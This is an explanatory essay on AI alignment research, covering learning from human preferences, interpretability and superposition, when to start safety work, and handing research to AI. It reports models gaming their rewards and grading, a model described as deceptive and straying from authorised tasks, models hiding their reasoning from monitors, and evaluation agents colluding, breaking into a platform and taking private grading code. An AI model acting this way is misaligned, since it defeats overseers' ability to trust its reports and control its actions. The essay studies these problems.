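Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, set out the main rival to the theory-first approach in the 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment". Christiano called AI *prosaic* if developers could build it by scaling up known methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If highly capable AI is built this way, researchers already have its basic ingredients and can test alignment methods on them. If no method works, they will at least have a concrete reason to urge caution.

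In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested one such method on video games and simulated robots:

1. The system tries a task, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour.
2. The person picks the clip that looks better.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
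4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

If the reward model gives two clips the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a 73% probability that a person will choose the first clip. If people keep choosing the second clip, training brings the scores closer together and then reverses them. With about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write a formula for a good one.

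OpenAI also reported a failure in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This is a small example of *reward gaming*, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

The method became far more useful when developers applied it to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed that year. No one could have tested this in 2014, when no language model was good enough to follow instructions, so the history supports Christiano's view that the right systems had to exist first.

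MIRI has come close to accepting Christiano's premise. It wrote in 2024 that, because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of its staff found it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

But the remaining failures resemble what the 2014 agenda warned about. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system must not only be able to work out what people intend but also pursue it. People understand that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction, for example, and use contraceptives anyway. Language models learned a great deal about what people mean as a by-product of predicting text, but training them to act on that knowledge reliably has proved harder.

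Developers were still struggling with alignment in late 2026. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's tests found a problem that its training had failed to prevent, but nobody knows how many problems such tests miss.

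According to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The simulated robot also gamed its grading in 2017, but its empty hand was visible from another angle.

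### Reading the inside of a network

If overseers can't trust a system's behaviour, they might look at how it produces that behaviour. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a neural network. It is partly a field adjacent to alignment, since some researchers simply want to understand networks, much as biologists want to understand cells. Others took it up because they see it as a step towards alignment. In an essay on open problems in AI safety, Hendrycks hoped for tools that detect when a model's answer conflicts with its internal representation of the truth, but called the existing ones very fragile.

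An obvious place to start is the single neuron, one of the network's adjustable units. The difficulty is that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. A network with two neurons could store three concepts like this:

| Concept present | First neuron | Second neuron |
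|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Tax law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can still distinguish the concepts. To detect cats, they multiply the two outputs by 1 and 0 and add the results, which gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Setting negative results to zero leaves only the signal for cats. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. When cats and tax law both appear, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.87, and the signal for each concept is half its usual strength.

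Someone who looked at one neuron at a time would find this network confusing. Researchers have therefore trained additional networks to find combinations of neurons that stand for single concepts. These networks take a lot of computation and introduce errors of their own.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the usual picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. In the table, the second neuron would count as one of these, because a positive value means tax law and a negative one means rain. The first would not, because its negative value could mean either. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, found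 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

The two findings are compatible but measure different things. A neuron could respond to cats in one text and tax law in another and still contribute only one at a time. The definition of a "main job" also matters a great deal, because a neuron can have one and still occasionally do other things. Someone who believes in superposition could accept much of both results, since superposition works best when concepts rarely occur together.

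If the findings hold for other models, they should make interpretability less work, since researchers could read many neurons directly. They would only partly help an overseer who wants to know whether a model is hiding something, because the answer may depend on many neurons at once. If ten neurons matter and each independently has a 90% chance of being easy to read, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are. The overseer also has to know how the neurons work together, and knowing what each one does isn't enough for that. A stronger test would be whether people who read neurons catch more deceptive models than people who read only the models' answers.

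Interpretability has to improve quickly just to make up for another method of oversight that is getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of trouble. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It found that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. In a November study by OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, which sped up in 2026.

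### When to start

Some AI safety researchers warn that early work may become obsolete when methods change. Few language-processing techniques survived the arrival of large pretrained networks, and few image-recognition techniques survived AlexNet. Someone working on AI safety in the late 2000s probably would not have invented an algorithm that people still use, but could have built a lasting dataset or trained students who became professors. On this view, someone who expects another upheaval should put more effort into people and data than into techniques.

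In other problems, datasets and tests have mostly outlasted methods, with some exceptions. ImageNet and the Protein Data Bank remained useful through several generations of methods, but language models made the Winograd sentences nearly useless as a test within a few years. Christiano's feedback method is an exception because it began with simulated robots and carried over to language models, probably because it depends on people comparing two results and hardly at all on the kind of network that produces them.

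A second reason to start early, even if much of the work is lost, is that alignment research may have to go through many successive stages, such as noticing a problem, defining it, measuring it, and then finding and testing solutions. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that early action is best for such tasks.

The invented waiting times from the beginning of this report, with a mean of 5 years for each step, suggest how large the effect is. Suppose highly capable AI arrives in 9 years, which was the median forecast when MIRI polled most of its researchers in 2023. The table compares a start now with a start 9 years earlier.

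| Problem | Chance of a solution after 9 years | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 83% | 97% |
| Five steps in sequence | 4% | 29% |

An early start helps a little with the one-step problem and makes success on the long one about eight times as likely. The long problem still probably stays unsolved, which is why MIRI came to prefer slowing down AI to speeding up research. If the early researchers work on a step that turns out to be unnecessary, the extra 9 years gain them nothing except perhaps some trained people.

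The third argument is that waiting is unsafe if highly capable AI arrives before the surrounding knowledge matures. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might build powerful systems from rules of thumb they barely understood. Soares later pointed to evolution, which produced human intelligence without any theory of it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that early decisions are hard to undo. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Flaws in a solution can also take years to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years.

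For the same reason, it would be dangerous to expect alignment to arrive as a by-product, as common sense largely did. Hendrycks asked whether general progress in AI would help with each of a list of safety problems. Better models should understand moral questions better, for example. But general progress may also make models more likely to seek power, as they become better at getting it, and may make lying more effective. Some alignment work also makes AI more capable. Hendrycks warned that training models on people's preferences tends to do this, because people prefer smarter models. Human feedback made ChatGPT, for example, both better behaved and far more popular.

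These arguments justify starting early but do not favour theory over experiments. Someone who accepts them all could still follow Christiano. There is also still a good case for delaying particular projects. In 2014 it would have made little sense to spend much money on monitoring the written reasoning of language models, since no model yet wrote out its reasoning.

### Letting AI do the research

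Since people may not finish this work in time, many researchers propose having AI do the rest. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a path on which people control AI systems' motivations and options well enough to use their labour. These systems would need to be safe enough to help align the next ones, but not perfectly aligned.

Soares and Fallenstein had already considered this idea in 2014 and thought it would work better for some problems than others. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor, because poor vision would give it no reason to do the job badly. But a system with a reason to deceive people can't safely design protections against deception. They also thought it risky to hand over a task before people understood exactly what it was. Someone who knows probability theory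 can ask a machine for faster approximations to it, but someone who doesn't can only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" and hope the machine produces what they need.

Results from 2026 support this distinction. AI did very well on safety work that people could state exactly. In October Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, though in some cases it had to fix bugs first. People had needed 20 person-years to verify one small operating system kernel. More secure software would make it harder for a misaligned system to break out of its restrictions, so this work is useful to alignment even though it doesn't make the system itself aligned.

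Other AI agents attacked the grading. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also used its research computers to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. A company that scored such agents on alignment research would have to expect some of them to try to manipulate the score.

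Alignment research is much harder to check than a proof, because it has no exact definition of success that a program like Lean could verify results against. A new training method could produce the same good test results by making a model more honest or by making it better at hiding its dishonesty.

Researchers can get around part of this difficulty by training a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal, and asking an AI to build a tool that finds it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can easily score the tool, and the AI can try thousands of designs. But people have to think of a flaw before they can plant it. A tool that finds every planted goal might still miss one that developed on its own in a model more capable than the people who designed the test.
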